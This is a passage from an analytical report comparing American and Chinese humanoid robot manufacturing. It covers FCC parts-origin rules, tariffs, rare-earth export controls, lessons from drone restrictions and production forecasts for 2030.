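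A company whose parts cost $46,000 per robot could spend just under $16,100 on foreign parts today, and just under $11,500 from 2029. Actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of parts, or $18,400 to $27,600, so a company that imported all its actuators would fail the test.

High American prices make the test easier to pass, because it goes by cost. Suppose every American part cost 2.8 times as much as the Chinese one, as Morgan Stanley's figures suggest. A maker that replaced 40 percent of its Chinese parts, measured at their Chinese price, would pay:

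$52,000 for American parts + $28,000 for Chinese parts = $80,000

The American share is 65 percent, so the robot would just about pass, but its parts would cost over 70 percent more than an all-Chinese set. Raising the American share to 75 percent in 2029 would increase the total to about $90,000.

The test may be weaker than it looks. It comes from the Buy American Act, a government purchasing law under which a component's origin usually depends on where it was made, not where its parts came from. An actuator built in an American plant from Chinese gears and magnets might therefore count entirely as American. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* adds that the component test does not apply to off-the-shelf products, so assembling such a robot in the United States might be enough. Sidley and Steptoe describe the test without this exception. The exception also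 seems unlikely to help a new model, because it covers goods already on general sale and nobody can sell a new model without authorization.

Makers of foreign robots can ask the Pentagon for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They must list every part and its country of origin, and give a dated plan for moving production to the United States. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for any company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

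These rules could affect American makers as well as Chinese ones. Tesla has been inspecting Chinese suppliers for Optimus, and the robots it builds in California could count as foreign unless enough of their parts come from American plants.

The ban has little effect on Chinese output for now. Unitree earned 13.3 percent of its 2025 revenue in the United States, Reuters reported, and it can keep selling the models it already sells there. Rueben Scriven of Interact Analysis told Demaitre that most Chinese humanoid makers had not entered the American market. He said the ban was more likely to hold back the American industry, because cheap Chinese robots were introducing customers to the technology. Researchers will also lose access to new low-cost robots from China. In the longer run, the ban protects American makers from price competition, which could persuade some to build larger factories.

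### Other American measures

| Measure | Status | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ban | In force for new models since July 2026 | Reserves future American sales for robots with mostly American parts |
| Pentagon list of companies it links to China's military | Added Unitree in 2026 | Discourages American defence buyers |
| GUARD Act | The House passed it in July 2026 as part of the yearly defence bill | Would stop the Pentagon buying Chinese humanoids |
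| Robot and machinery tariffs on security grounds | No new tariffs during talks that run to April 2027 | Could raise the price of foreign robots, parts and machine tools |

The GUARD Act would bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by "foreign adversaries", including China. Demaitre reports that the FCC ban doesn't apply to federal purchases, so the act would fill a gap. But Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, predicts a limited effect because the Pentagon already faces other purchasing restrictions. Congress was apparently still working on the defence bill in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent both armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

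Chinese-made robots already faced American tariffs in June, according to Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). On 28 October President Trump accepted a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. He ordered trade talks but imposed no new tariffs. Stan reports that if the talks fail, Trump's options include tariffs, quotas and a programme to encourage investment in American production.

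Tariffs on finished robots would help American makers, but tariffs on machinery could hurt them. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, could not confirm that any American company builds precision grinders or small gear grinders in volume. A company opening a gear factory in Ohio would have to import those machines, so a tariff on them would make the factory more expensive.

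### China's export controls

Since April 2025, Chinese companies have needed a licence to export several rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets that contain them. Licences let Beijing decide which foreign companies get magnets and how long they wait. That month, Musk told investors that the rules were affecting Optimus and that China wanted assurances that Tesla would not use the magnets for weapons.

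In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended them a month later, until 10 November 2026, as part of a truce with Washington. That date has now passed, so the wider rules could return unless the two governments extended the truce. In August 2026 Reuters reported that China was responding to American restrictions with export curbs on selected US organisations. One-year truces are too short for a company to rely on when planning a motor factory that will run for ten years.

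A complete cut-off of Chinese magnets would probably delay American makers but not stop them at the volumes JPMorgan forecasts. If each robot uses 3 kilograms of magnets, 300,000 robots would need only 900 tonnes, which the new plants outside China could supply if other customers took less. Losing Chinese magnets would be a far more serious problem at tens of millions of robots a year.

### The bubble warning

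In November 2025 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that a bubble could form in humanoid robots. More than 150 Chinese companies were making them, and over half were start-ups or newcomers from other industries. The agency worried that very similar robots would flood the market and leave less room for research.

It had good reason to worry. A month earlier, the Beijing company Noetix had launched a child-sized humanoid for 9,998 yuan (about $1,400), and Unitree's average price fell by more than a third in 2025. Few of the robots go to factories yet, and most of the 150 companies will probably fail or merge.

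That would hurt their investors more than output. China's solar and electric-car companies fought long price wars while their industries kept growing, because the survivors took over the customers and workers of those that failed. But those industries had a mass market. If theatres and laboratories stop buying humanoids before factories start, Chinese output could fall for a year or two.

China also depends on foreign suppliers. Its screw makers import most of their key equipment, and Unitree warned in its prospectus that export controls could disrupt its supply of imported parts, according to Reuters.

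### What restrictions did for American drones

The United States has already tried to replace China's small-drone industry. Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones in 2019, and in 2020 the Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to DJI, the Chinese market leader. In December 2025 the FCC banned new foreign drone models, and it later did the same with robots.

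American drone output stayed small for most of that time. Skydio, the best-known American maker, stopped selling to consumers in 2023 to concentrate on business and government customers. In November 2025 the army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said the army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million over the next two to three years. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy, had built about two million in 2024 alone. It did this using Chinese parts and constant orders from its army, rather than by keeping Chinese products out.

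Skydio also shows that a company can assemble a product at home and still depend on China. In October 2024 Beijing sanctioned Skydio for selling drones to Taiwan and cut off the company's main source of batteries. Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone for several months.

The robotics adviser Georg Stieler says in Demaitre's article that restrictions can improve security but do not by themselves create a competitive industry. The record fits this, but the early drone rules mostly affected government buyers, while shops and businesses could still buy from DJI. The ban on new models for all buyers is only a year old, and the FCC eased it within two weeks, including for drones with enough American content.

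Humanoids differ from drones in two ways that favour American makers. DJI dominated the American drone market before the restrictions began, whereas few Chinese humanoid makers have entered the American market. Tesla is much larger and richer than any American drone company was. But a humanoid has far more precision parts than a drone, so American makers have more to replace. The Pentagon began to offer drone makers large orders only in December 2025, with a plan to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. If American drone output rises quickly now, it will be hard to separate the effect of the ban from that of the orders.

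### Who will make more robots in 2030

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese makers to ship 446,000 humanoids in 2030, and JPMorgan forecasts American output of 300,000 to 400,000. If both forecasts were right, the United States would make 40 to 47 percent of the two countries' total.

American makers would have to grow much faster than Chinese ones to get there. If Tesla has built 400 robots a week since August, American output for 2026 will be around 10,000, including the robots that Tesla keeps. That output would have to grow 30- to 40-fold in four years, more than doubling every year. Chinese makers would need to grow about ninefold from the 50,000 that Morgan Stanley expects this year, or 73 percent a year. China has many companies that could contribute, and its makers have already grown faster than that from a smaller base.

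The American forecast depends mainly on one factory. If Tesla's delays with Optimus match those with the Model 3, the Fremont line will reach a steady 20,000 robots a week in about spring 2030. It would then build close to 800,000 that year, more than Morgan Stanley expects all of China to build. For that to happen, Tesla's robot hands would have to work, its suppliers would have to multiply the world's output of several precision parts, and American plants would have to make enough of those parts to meet the 75 percent threshold. Tesla probably won't meet all these conditions, so China is likely to make more robots in 2030, but its lead depends more on Tesla's problems than its present share of shipments suggests.

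### Who could expand faster in an all-out effort

In a national emergency, either government could guarantee orders and override most rules. Makers would then need to add gear-cutting, motor-winding and magnet-pressing machines as quickly as possible.

The United States would start with too few machine tools. It used $11.4 billion of them in 2025 and imported $5.8 billion, according to Sun. Replacing all those imports would take an 83 percent increase in American machine-tool output, even if demand did not grow. In the first nine months of 2026, American orders rose 45 percent, mostly from aerospace, power generation, munitions and shipbuilding, and imports of gear-making machines rose 77 percent. A government at war would probably want more from all four industries, so robot makers would have to compete with them for machine tools. Sun finds that shortages of people, castings and imported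 components limit how fast American machine-tool makers can expand, and money alone can't fix those shortages in a year.

China can build a factory in less than half the time most Western countries need, and it already refines more than 90 percent of the world's magnet metals. It would also start with a larger robot industry. If both countries doubled their output every year, starting from this year's 50,000 robots in China and 10,000 in the United States, the United States would remain a little over two years behind.

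Allied countries could do more than anything else to change which country builds robots faster. If Japan and Germany supplied the United States and stopped selling grinding machines to China, Chinese gear and screw makers would have to expand with the machines they already own and less precise Chinese ones. American makers could also buy reducers from Harmonic Drive while they built their own plants. Current American rules discourage this by treating Japanese and German parts as foreign. Sidley notes that a similar Pentagon purchasing rule already counts parts from countries with defence-trade agreements, which the government could use as a model for changing the FCC test.

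AI might also give the United States an advantage if it could teach inexperienced workers to run precision machines, or if it could design joints that need less grinding. But Chinese factories could use similar AI within months or a few years, and they would apply it to many more machines. China could probably expand production faster for at least the first two or three years of an all-out effort. After that, much would depend on whether the United States had kept its access to Japanese and German machine tools and built up enough magnet production outside China.
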